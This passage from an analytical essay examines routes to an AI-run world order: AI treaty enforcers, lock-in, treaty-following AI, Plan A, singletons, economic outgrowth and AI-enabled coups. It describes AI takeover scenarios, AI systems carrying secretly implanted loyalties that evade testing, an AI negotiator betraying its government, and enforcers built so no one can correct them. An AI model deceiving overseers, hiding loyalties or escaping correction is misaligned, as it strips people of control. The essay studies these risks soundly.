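That would help, but trust in a national system does not transfer easily to a common one. An American president might rely on a military AI because Americans built it, American engineers can inspect it, and the president can order them to switch it off. The other side would have helped build a common enforcer, and the president could not switch it off. The adviser might also be untrustworthy. Its recommendation to sign would sound just as sensible if a rival had corrupted it or if it was trying to gain a share of the enforcer's power.

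In the last step, small agreements grow into large ones. The essay does not specify an order, but two states might first let a shared system identify missile launches, so that neither mistook a satellite launch for an attack. They might then let it count their warheads, later take custody of some, and finally command the only weapons able to stop an invasion. The essay predicts that this would happen fast and end with states permanently giving up military power, because all of them would prefer that to leaving the balance of power open to a future challenge.

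This is the least secure step. Each small agreement can shift power. If both states cut their missiles from 1,000 to 100, the one with better missile defences gains, because defences that can stop only a few dozen missiles matter much more against 100 than against 1,000. The other state might refuse that cut or the next one. A state that expected to grow stronger would also rather not lock in the current balance of power. Small agreements would build up most easily if each kept the states' relative strength about the same until the enforcer was strong enough to guarantee the whole settlement.

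### A settlement that nobody can leave

States that had disarmed would be helpless if the enforcer's aims changed after ten years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could make an institution far more stable than any in history. It claims that such an institution could go on pursuing its agenda for millions of years or more, provided that most of the leading economic and military powers agreed to found it and made it strong enough to defend itself. This would require AI roughly as capable as people, but not superintelligence. One agenda the paper mentions is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

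Human institutions change partly because their officials retire, die, or want things the founders did not. An institution run by AI could store digital copies of its rules in many places and repair any that became damaged. Its systems might still change their values as they learned from experience. When a difficult case arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of an original system and brief it on the facts. If a border raid occurred fifty years after the treaty, the fresh copy would judge whether it was an invasion without being influenced by habits formed since the treaty. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and let them debate, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds.

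*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that this is feasible, not that states are likely to choose it. It also assumes that we will learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, which we cannot yet do. A majority vote corrects random errors, but it would not correct a hidden flaw that every system had acquired in training, and stability would then preserve that flaw.

Permanence also makes the negotiations harder. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that the longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. A government might accept a poor quota in a five-year fishing treaty, but it would have reason to haggle for years to avoid a permanently poor share of the world's military power, and the balance might shift in the meantime. The founders could reduce the risk by allowing changes that all the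 major powers approved. Any major power could then block a change, though it still could not leave.

Ordinary arms treaties let states leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. If a state could leave the AI settlement in the same way and then disable the enforcer's sensors and weapons on its territory, it would do so once it was strong enough to profit. The other states, expecting this, would be in B's original position. A settlement is therefore stable only if no party can withdraw, even by force. The enforcer has to be strong enough that no founder, including the most powerful, would gain by fighting its way out.

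This requirement is the hardest part of the agreement view to reconcile with how governments behave. A president who joined an inspectorate could later reverse the decision, as could a successor, but arming a successful enforcer would bind every later government. The enforcer would be most reliable when it was hardest to correct. Even if its mandate were narrow, such as preventing invasions and secret superintelligence projects, the states would have no army to hold it to those limits.

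### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a weaker arrangement that would leave every army under national control. A treaty-following AI is an agent that obeys its state except when an order would breach a named treaty. If such agents ran a country's military logistics under a treaty against invasion, they would move fuel to a base for an exercise but refuse to move it to the border for an attack. Unlike an AI enforcer, they would have no mandate to stop another state's army.

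The proposal addresses three political obstacles to treaties on advanced AI. States dislike intrusive inspections because inspectors may learn military secrets. A state that leads in AI may break a promise to share the benefits later. And AI agents may find loopholes in a treaty, with or without orders from their governments. If states could confirm that an agent was built to follow a treaty, they might need to monitor less of its daily activity. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that such treaties could forbid agents from breaking into important national networks or supporting coups, and that the same method could strengthen trade agreements, alliances and human rights law.

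All this depends on solving technical and legal problems that *Treaty-Following AI* describes as open, including how an agent should interpret an ambiguous treaty. An agent might also refuse a lawful order by mistake. A defence ministry would worry about that more than a trade ministry would, because an army whose agents stop to interpret a treaty during an attack may lose.

The device also works only to the extent that the state would find it hard to replace. A government that wanted to invade could retrain its agents, buy ordinary ones, or send human soldiers. In the example, A gains at least 20 by reopening the 60/40 split, so the agents would deter it only if replacing them cost more than 20. Early warning would not be enough for B, because the shift might be over by the time B saw A replacing its agents, and war would then give B nothing. Treaty-following AI is therefore more useful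 between states whose relative strength is fairly stable than between states in the middle of an AI race.

It may still matter more for an AI-run order than its modest design suggests. Through a series of separate procurement contracts, every major army could come to depend on agents that refused to invade. If no government could quickly replace those agents, AI systems would be enforcing a rule about the use of force worldwide, with no central authority and no transfer of weapons.

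### Plan A

The most detailed cooperative proposal is Plan A, set out in *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, an American research group that had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

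*Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, at its simplest, as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI. Each gets time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan starts with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stopping the training of new models, and long negotiations follow. The pause could work by limiting data centres to running existing models and checking that they do nothing else.

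The plan does not aim at a permanent stop, which the project calls Plan S, because its supporters expect such a pause to break down eventually and the race to resume, possibly in worse conditions. The longer the pause lasted, the more likely someone would be to develop superintelligence in secret. *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, compares the pause with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years. The supporters therefore think it is better to build superintelligence while an agreement is working than to wait for it to fail.

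For most of Plan A, two governments make rules for AI, and countries keep their armies and missiles pointed at each other. They hand power to AI systems only near the end, once they have come to trust them. The scenario includes little about how they deal with the remaining nuclear weapons at that point, or what happens to a nuclear state that declines. It gives much more detail on how states might agree to slow AI down than on how they would let it command their forces.

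Verifying that a rival is keeping an agreement does not stop the rival from breaking it later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips built to enforce agreed rules, considers two rival blocs. Cooperation roughly preserves the balance of power between them, while racing exposes both to a significant risk of catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. With verification alone, one bloc might suddenly leave the agreement and use its chips to race ahead. If the other thought this plausible, the agreement would become unstable and dangerous. Chips that blocked prohibited uses would make a sudden break harder, though a state that physically controlled them might eventually find a way around the restrictions.

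The project does not treat Plan A as the likely outcome. It gives a 40% chance to two plans in which the United States and China race at nearly full speed, and another 30% to an even worse one. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the political prospects were even poorer, because leaders would have to accept by 2028 that there was a race to superintelligence and that any response had to involve China, whereas most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave such systems in private hands. Nationalising the AI industry might make the deal easier to enforce, but it would also put the technology closer to the armed forces.

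### Whether a faster race would produce a deal

Fast change makes promises less reliable, because a state that needs a promise while it is weak may soon be strong enough to do without it. It also makes failure more damaging, which gives states more reason to negotiate. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts both points and leans towards agreement, arguing that as one actor approached a decisive lead, the others would negotiate or threaten while they still could.

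The worked example shows when the second effect would outweigh the first. Suppose that racing carries some chance of a catastrophe that leaves A with nothing, and that A otherwise expects to get 80 from racing. A does better with a binding agreement worth 60 if it puts the chance of catastrophe above one in four. Below that, it does better to race, if it isn't worried about an attack. A leader who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is exaggerated will therefore see much less reason to sign than one who shares the AI Futures Project's fears, even if both want the same thing for their country.

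A large increase in wealth could also favour agreement. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI and robots. If a secure 40% share would make a state's people enormously rich, the state has little economic reason to risk it for 90%. But wealth does not protect a state from a rival with overwhelming military power, and governments may care more about that protection than about wealth.

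One reader commented on *Freeing Thucydides* that, as the stakes rise, states may find the chance of losing intolerable, and the situation "ends in fire". The reader asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one side taking everything. The essay neglects this possibility and has no real answer to the question, but its own account suggests why the order of events matters. Systems that can win a war may arrive before those that can make and enforce a deal, because designing a weapon doesn't require the enemy's trust. The gap could last months or years, and during it states would face the worst of the commitment problem with only the remedies that existed before AI.

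### Who would be bargaining, and with what

The example treats A and B as if each had one set of interests. In practice, leaders would negotiate, and might bargain for their own benefit. The league that the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed in 1713 would have protected its princes against rebellious subjects as well as against each other. Two leaders with loyal AI systems could include a similar clause today, requiring the enforcer to defend each government against any uprising or coup. They might accept less territory or wealth for their countries in return for their own security for life.

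*Freeing Thucydides* itself warns that leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the result permanent. That prospect could make a deal more likely, since a ruler who fears his own generals more than a foreign army may be glad to give up his country's army in exchange for a guarantee that he stays in office. But an elected president couldn't easily offer a rival dictator such a guarantee in public, and citizens or officers who learned of it would have a strong reason to stop the deal while they still could.

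The AI systems might have interests too. In one ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems negotiate a settlement on behalf of their governments. The Chinese system secretly betrays its own side, and a coup later replaces the Chinese government. The scenario is fictional, but it shows a weakness in any plan whose details people don't follow. Negotiators who understand the treaty better than their governments do can trade away things the governments didn't know were at stake.

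Even a deal between honest negotiators would reflect the balance of force on the day they made it. If A would win with probability 0.6, a deal would give it between 50 and 70. At 0.75 the range is 65 to 85, and at 0.9 it is 80 to 100. If A is growing stronger, B should therefore want to settle early and A should want to wait. If each side expects to become the stronger one, both will want to wait. American and Chinese behaviour fits this pattern fairly well, since the United States leads and China apparently believes it can catch up. A deal becomes more likely when neither side is confident, or when both fear the race more than they fear each other.

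States with no forces to bargain with would depend on the generosity of the rest. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, could not threaten anyone to get a share, and would probably count on the larger powers to see its independence as easy to guarantee. A great power that waited too long could become just as dependent. In the example, once A's chance of winning reaches 0.9, B expects to gain nothing from war and would accept almost any offer. If a trustworthy enforcer became available only after that point, A would have little reason to let B help design it.

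## The view that one power would impose it

A state that could win any war with almost no losses would not need its rivals' consent. In the earlier example, A leaves B part of the disputed territory because A would lose 10 by fighting and might be defeated. If A were certain to win and could disarm B without any losses, it would expect the full 100 from a war, and B would have nothing to bargain with. Some writers think the first state or coalition to build superintelligence could gain that advantage over the rest of the world.

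### From a technological lead to a singleton

Bostrom worked out the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A decisive strategic advantage makes world domination possible, but a project could have one and never use it. Bostrom therefore had to argue both that a leading project might get this advantage and that it would then use it to form a singleton.

The first part depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Katja Grace writes in her summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), that a faster takeoff, meaning a faster climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, widens that gap. Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The loser was one month late in putting a person into space and five years late in building missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting only days would be over before a rival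 even one month behind had begun its own, but during one lasting decades, several projects would probably advance together.

In between, a modest head start can still be enough. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and the second project begins six months after the first. In each project, people do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, then the AI does most of it and finishes in three. When the leader finishes, its rival is six months in and still three months away from its own AI taking over the work. The leader has the only superintelligence for six months, even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

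Bostrom also had to explain why the leader would use those months to take over. Human governments often hold back from conquest even when they might succeed. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much, because it values what it has more than what it might add. Officials follow rules and customs that they would sometimes benefit from breaking, and they know that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. Conspirators also fear each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25, so each has some reason to leave the existing rules alone.

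An AI might lack all these restraints. It could value the millionth factory as much as the first and foresee the results of a takeover more clearly than people can. If it were a single agent, it would have no accomplices to fear. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to form a singleton.

Developers could build an AI like this, but they may build a different kind. They could train a system to respect limits, or to have no goals that world domination would serve. A system that ran as thousands of separate copies might also face the conspirators' problem if the copies' goals diverged. And if the AI obeyed a government, people would still choose the aims, so human caution about risking everything would remain. The AI would mainly remove practical obstacles, by making the outcome easier to predict and reducing the number of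 accomplices the government needed.

It would also make conquest less deadly and destructive, which may matter more than anything else on Bostrom's list. Even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it could have conquered the world only by killing enormous numbers of people. Bostrom imagined a state so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with no deaths and hardly any damage. Many governments that would never start a nuclear war might be willing to do that.

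### How the first AGI project could become a government

Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* applies this reasoning to the organisations that might build AGI. It assumes that the builders can make AI systems reliably follow their intentions, so someone has to decide what those intentions are. A project would write a document telling its systems whom to obey and what to refuse, and its governing board would normally settle any case the document left unclear. If a general asked the system to plan a blockade and the document did not mention blockades, the board would decide. The board could also rewrite the document, so it would control the present systems and the later ones they helped build.

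Control of this kind would not by itself give the project control of the world. A company's board has the final word on its software today, but the company still pays taxes and obeys courts. The argument therefore depends on a second premise, that a large enough intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence and put the project far ahead of everyone else. The third premise is that nobody would stop the project in time. If all three hold, the project would in effect become a world government, whatever its legal status. It alone would decide whether to give power away, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders.

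The note lists things such a project might be able to do:

- automate more than 99% of the economy
- build its own army very rapidly
- disarm all other military powers without bloodshed
- manoeuvre other governments into doing what it wanted, without using force
- stop others from developing superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force
- seize the resources of space and keep others out.

Forethought calls the list speculative, and nobody has demonstrated any item on it. Some items would take much longer than others. Persuasion and computer sabotage mostly require software, so they might become possible soon after a breakthrough. An army needs metal, factories and electricity, and a design that an AI finishes in an afternoon may take months to manufacture. Disarming a nuclear power without bloodshed would mean disabling its weapons before anybody could fire them. The project would have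 to stay ahead and safe until it could do the slower items too.

A founder might not have to act alone. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men overthrew each empire. Others answered that the Spaniards owed much of their success to European diseases and to the many local rebels who joined them in the hope of gaining from a Spanish victory. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. Its rise might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and in charge when the war ended. If so, other countries' armies would help carry out the conquest, and their combined strength would be a poor measure of how well the world could resist.

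### Companies, states and coalitions as founders

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely of the three to become a world government. The state where the company operates starts with far more military power. It can monitor the company and, when the danger becomes clear, seize it or threaten to. A company may well build the first AGI, but in Forethought's view its government would then take over the project, probably hastily and without consulting its allies.

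That argument is good as long as the government notices in time and can do without the company. A company whose systems already ran the tax office and the air force would be harder to seize, especially if ministers relied on those systems alone to learn what the company was doing. Its executives could also help the government dominate others in return for keeping their positions. The state would then found the world order, although people in the company might hold a large share of the power.

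No domestic authority could seize a project that the government itself ran. Other countries could still demand copies of the AI model by threatening war or refusing to sell parts the project needed for its chips. A leading state that depended on foreign factories might have to give in.

A coalition of governments would face fewer capable opponents than a single leader, because some of the states that could have threatened that leader would be members. It would have more military power than any one member, and it could include the entire supply chain for advanced chips. Forethought names the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as likely members. The Netherlands would contribute far more than its army, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. China could still threaten the coalition, but it would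 not have Dutch help.

Like the conspirators, members would also have to trust each other, since the strongest could exclude the rest once they had all excluded everyone else. Forethought suggests giving each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes. If votes followed population, a member might take control by adding citizens, perhaps digital ones. The note also proposes a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. But by then one country might have most of the data centres and all the soldiers it needed. The commitment problem would return inside the coalition, and the Dutch could lose the influence their machines had given them.

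Countries outside the coalition would have more reason to act before the project succeeded. The note warns that the prospect of a world government would tempt them to steal models, neglect safety or attack. It recommends promising them large benefits and giving credible assurances of their sovereignty. Patell and Guest's work on American reassurance suggests how hard this would be when everyone knows who is about to win. A coalition makes success more likely partly by making the outcome easier to foresee, but this also makes its promises less credible.

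### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly everything. He sets aside the possibility that other states would use force to prevent it.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so that if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson argues that AGI and robots could alter this. A country could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output and hence still more workers, and the growth rate itself would rise. In his simplified model, with no trade or copying of technology, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output at time *t* is then

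Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose that a bloc begins with 60% of world output and grows by 3% a year, while everyone else together has 40% and grows by 2%.

| Year | Bloc's output | Output of the rest | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Nobody in the rest of the world becomes poorer, and output there almost triples. But a bloc with 98% of the world's factories could build an army the others could not match. The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, which no real economy can reach, so it describes a phase of growth that would end when technology or resources ran out.

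When countries trade, they have to be counted as one bloc. A country with 25% of world output, about the American share today, would fall behind if the countries producing the other 75% traded with each other and had the same technology. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States might pass half alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to other output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the American share to 73%, close to his estimate of about 70%.

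The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Davidson is least sure about this. Followers can grow faster than leaders because they don't have to make the discoveries themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, and German factories would use them to build the next generation of machines. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales and accept a smaller economy today in exchange for a larger share of the world's economy later.

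In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replied that copying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get hired to learn them. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else, if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reply is convincing about secrets inside a data centre, but less so about products, because a country that wants to grow by selling new machines has to let foreigners have them.

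A company has a harder task. Refusing sales that help competitors is easier for one company than for a whole country, but a company needs physical capital as well as intelligence. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of its own would overtake that after nine doublings, at $512 trillion. To do it in nine months, before a rival caught up in AI, its factories and robots would have to double every month, with its government watching throughout. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later wrote that faster doubling had become more plausible.

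Space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more resources than all the economies on Earth combined. If countries divided this energy in proportion to their existing output, the leader's share would not rise, but the others could no longer catch up when the leader ran out of new technology to develop. Davidson considers it plausible, though uncertain, that the first country to arrive could take much more than its proportional share.

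Growth gives other countries more warning than a sudden disarming strike, but less justification for responding. A government can explain to its citizens why it must answer an attack, but it would find it harder to justify a war because another country's economy had grown by 30% a year, even if waiting was more dangerous. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

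### Who would rule

A winning state would not necessarily produce an AI-run order. Suppose the United States won such a race and forbade every other country to build superintelligence, and its monitoring system then found a hidden data centre in the mountains of another country.

In one version, the system reports the site, the president decides whether to attack, and machines carry out any attack. Because people rule through AI here, this is an American empire rather than an AI-run order. It could gradually become an AI-run order if later presidents, afraid of letting a rival escape, came to approve every strike within seconds.

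In another version, the founders give the system a standing duty to disable such sites and make sure that no later president can stop it. AI now rules for people, at least in this domain, so the order is AI-run even if human governments make every other decision and everyone is pleased with the result. The founders might prefer this version because they fear their own successors, or because a rule that a president can suspend would not deter anybody.

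In the last version, the system disables the foreign data centre and then the American ones, because they could be used to build something able to replace it. This also leads to an AI-run order, but one that no state chose, in which AI rules over people against their will, including those in the state that won.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a major disagreement among experts over whether one actor could use AI to defeat all others. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Proponents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of the technology, but believe nobody will be able to control it. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without letting any actor defeat all others. The argument that a state would found an AI-run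 world order therefore requires that AI be powerful enough to overcome every army and that someone learn to control it before the race ends. A government that hurries to win makes it less likely that the control problem will be solved in time.

### How large a lead is decisive

The faster technology advances, the more a lead of a given length matters. At ten times today's pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

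That comparison also shows that imposing a world order takes much more than winning battles. The coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army within weeks but left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, it then fought insurgents for years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. An AI-equipped victor might govern a conquered country far more effectively than the Americans governed Iraq, since machines could watch and patrol it continuously. But that is a further assumption about AI, and winning battles easily would not prove it.

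*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will accelerate most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. It compares the effect on human institutions to a century of ordinary technological change in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Foreign governments would have little time to notice the leading country's advantage and agree on a response. But that country's own cabinet would have just as little time to decide whether to attempt the largest seizure of power in history. It might hesitate until the chance had passed, or let the AI decide.

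### Whether the power would stay in one place

AI could become immensely powerful without making any one owner dominant. As Grace points out, all the copies of a system taken together could be more capable than humanity while working for thousands of different customers. Each copy would serve its own customer, such as a bank or an Indian ministry, so nobody could direct all of them at a single purpose.

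Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to the same discussion, thought technology usually develops this way. He argued that a small group gains more by selling an invention widely than by keeping it, and that the rest of the world soon overtakes a group that keeps it. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, the equivalent of spending $10 trillion, to compete with everyone else. A project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, and large AI companies now spend far more than the team Christiano had in mind. By his reasoning, states also have an advantage over companies, because a government can pay for a project without having to sell the results.

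AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a related objection, which is that if progress is gradual, many projects contribute, technology spreads through trade and theft, and weaker powers combine against the leader. The objection is strong against a lone project that expects to out-invent the world, but weaker against a coalition that already contains most of the important projects, because the powers that might have combined against it have joined it. Export controls on AI chips are an early example of states trying to keep the technology inside such a group, and Davidson thinks extending them is the most likely way for one bloc to outgrow its rivals.

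### Whether the winner would want to rule

On the imposition view, a leader could impose a world order without wanting to run the world, simply out of fear that somebody else will catch up. Most governments have shown no interest in administering the whole world, and many Americans would object to making friendly democracies poorer in order to dominate them. But if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, the second owner might use it to take revenge or to build weapons that nobody can defend against. Bostrom observed in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, particularly in technologies that mattered to its security. A president could do this while sincerely believing it was self-defence.

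The resulting order might be quite limited. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a US promise not to interfere in its affairs. Both governments would sign, but China would do so because it had already lost, and the promise would last only as long as the United States chose to keep it.

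It is easier to imagine a cautious government imposing a world order out of fear than out of a desire for conquest, but even a fearful government might not do it. It might doubt its estimate of how far ahead it was, since a mistake could mean nuclear war, or it might decide that an ally with superintelligence was no threat. It would also need soldiers and officials willing to carry out the plan, unless machines had already replaced them.

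## The view that automated armies would remove the human veto

A ruler who wants to seize power at home or conquer other countries needs many people to carry out the plan, and those people can refuse. If machines did the work of soldiers, a few people could use force without anyone else's cooperation. Eventually, the machines might be able to use force without any human cooperation.

### Soldiers who refused

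On 19 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, announced that they had taken power. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. Thousands of people built barricades around the building. The plotters planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB commando unit assigned to lead the assault, refused to attack, and several generals also opposed the plan. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night, and the next day the defence minister withdrew the troops. The plotters had enough firepower to take the parliament, but too few people were willing to use it against a crowd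 of Russians.

A commander's refusal does not always stop an operation. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led his soldiers into the city, where the army killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. A court martial sent Xu to prison for five years. China's leaders had summoned units from several regions and could replace a commander who would not obey. The Soviet plotters had fewer reliable units, and each officer who hesitated gave the others a reason to wait.

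Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan measured how much such refusals matter in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. For nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were about 46 times higher if large numbers of soldiers or police stopped supporting the government. A campaign with a 20% chance of success without such defections (odds of 1 to 4) would have a 92% chance with them (odds of 46 to 4). The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of producing defections.

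These figures probably overstate what refusal achieves by itself, because soldiers also abandon governments they can see are losing. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large defections. Strikes, boycotts and resignations can also make a country ungovernable, and they too depend on the government needing people.

Soldiers have refused to fire on their fellow citizens more often than they have refused to attack foreigners. Troops who do refuse to fight a foreign enemy often do so late in a long war, as in October 1918, when German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British fleet. The human veto therefore protects a country's own people better than it protects its neighbours.

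### Machines loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could take over a country without winning over its soldiers. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Such a takeover could involve machines that openly obey one leader, machines that are secretly loyal to someone, or the most capable AI being available to only a few people.

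Open loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a government expects a war and rushes robot soldiers into service. The president is commander in chief, so having them obey presidential orders seems proper. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but do not settle which takes priority when the two conflict. Two years later, the president orders the robots to surround the legislature, with a carefully written legal justification. Some human soldiers would recognise a coup and refuse, but the robots might comply.

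A hidden loyalty would start earlier, inside an AI company or a government project. In one of Forethought's illustrative stories, the director of an American project replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that officials will misuse his technology, so he has the systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later generation of AI. The military tests the systems it buys but doesn't find the loyalty, because the testers' AI is weaker than his. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends combat robots to surround the White House.

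Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought acknowledges that this deception is basic and easy to detect. Anyone trying to put a hidden loyalty into a major model today would need to do a lot of technical work, and their colleagues would probably notice. The risk would grow if AI systems took over that work and nobody else understood what they were doing.

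Exclusive access to the best AI could be dangerous even if the army's machines obeyed the right people. A small group with that access could hack the army's robots, or design weapons and build them in secret. It could also use AI to plan an ordinary coup, by finding gaps in the constitution and writing propaganda. The army would not have to be fully automated for this to work. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. But troops who hesitate to shoot other soldiers may not hesitate to shoot robots, so a partly automated coup might meet more resistance than those coups did.

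Copies of one AI model also don't vary the way human commanders do, so they are more likely to all obey an order. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All ten obey with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the units instead run on copies of one model that has a 10% chance of refusing, all ten obey with probability 90%, because the copies react to the order in the same way. If they are split among three independently built models, each with a 10% chance of refusing, the probability is 0.9³, or about 73%. Real commanders' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another, but the calculation supports Forethought's advice that armies should buy AI from several suppliers. Forethought also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

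The same uniformity could make machines a stronger safeguard than soldiers. A model that refused illegal orders 99% of the time would leave plotters a 1% chance, and the threat of a court martial would not make it obey. Forethought wants developers to build in such refusals. But armed forces would worry about delays in battle, as they would with treaty-following AI, and an enemy could try to trick the weapons into stopping. According to Forethought, existing military AI systems follow instructions and leave legal questions to their human operators. If designers removed the operators without changing that rule, nobody would be left to refuse illegal orders.

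An automated army would also depend on people for some time. Technicians would repair its robots, and other workers would run its power stations and make its chips. These workers could strike until machines were able to do their jobs. The human veto would disappear only when the ruler could do without them as well as soldiers, which would require much more automation than replacing the infantry.

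### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if nobody tried to seize power. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its official work, the government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to respect the results.

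The change would come through decisions that each seemed sensible. A tax office would replace its clerks because software made fewer mistakes, and an army would replace its drivers because roadside bombs killed them. Companies that used AI would grow faster and pay more of the country's tax, so ministers would listen to them more than to unemployed voters. A country that declined to automate might fall behind its rivals. The influence people now have as workers could pass to AI systems and their owners without anyone voting on it.

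Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well institutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway has remained a democracy despite enormous oil revenues since the 1970s. But its government still needed Norwegian police officers and soldiers, and the country already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Citizens of today's democracies could similarly write rules on the ownership and control of AI, but they would have to do so before their labour lost its value, while they still had the power to insist on those rules.

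Zweibelson (2023) argues in *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a US Marine Corps journal, that war might also become too complicated for people to direct. He points out that people have so far created every weapon and every theory of war. Commanders who use AI either approve its actions or set limits in advance. If a far more intelligent system developed its own methods of war, its commanders might not understand what they were approving. For example, an officer shown a plan of 40 linked operations in finance, shipping and orbit could see that the computer predicted victory, but could not judge whether a human strategist would call the plan an act of war or a trap.

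Zweibelson thought in 2023 that such systems were decades or even centuries away, and he offered the idea as speculation that armed forces should discuss. Superior intelligence alone would not remove the human veto, because a government could refuse to carry out any plan its officers couldn't explain, even if that sometimes meant losing an advantage. That policy would be hard to keep if an opponent had dropped it and was winning.

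### What armed forces are doing

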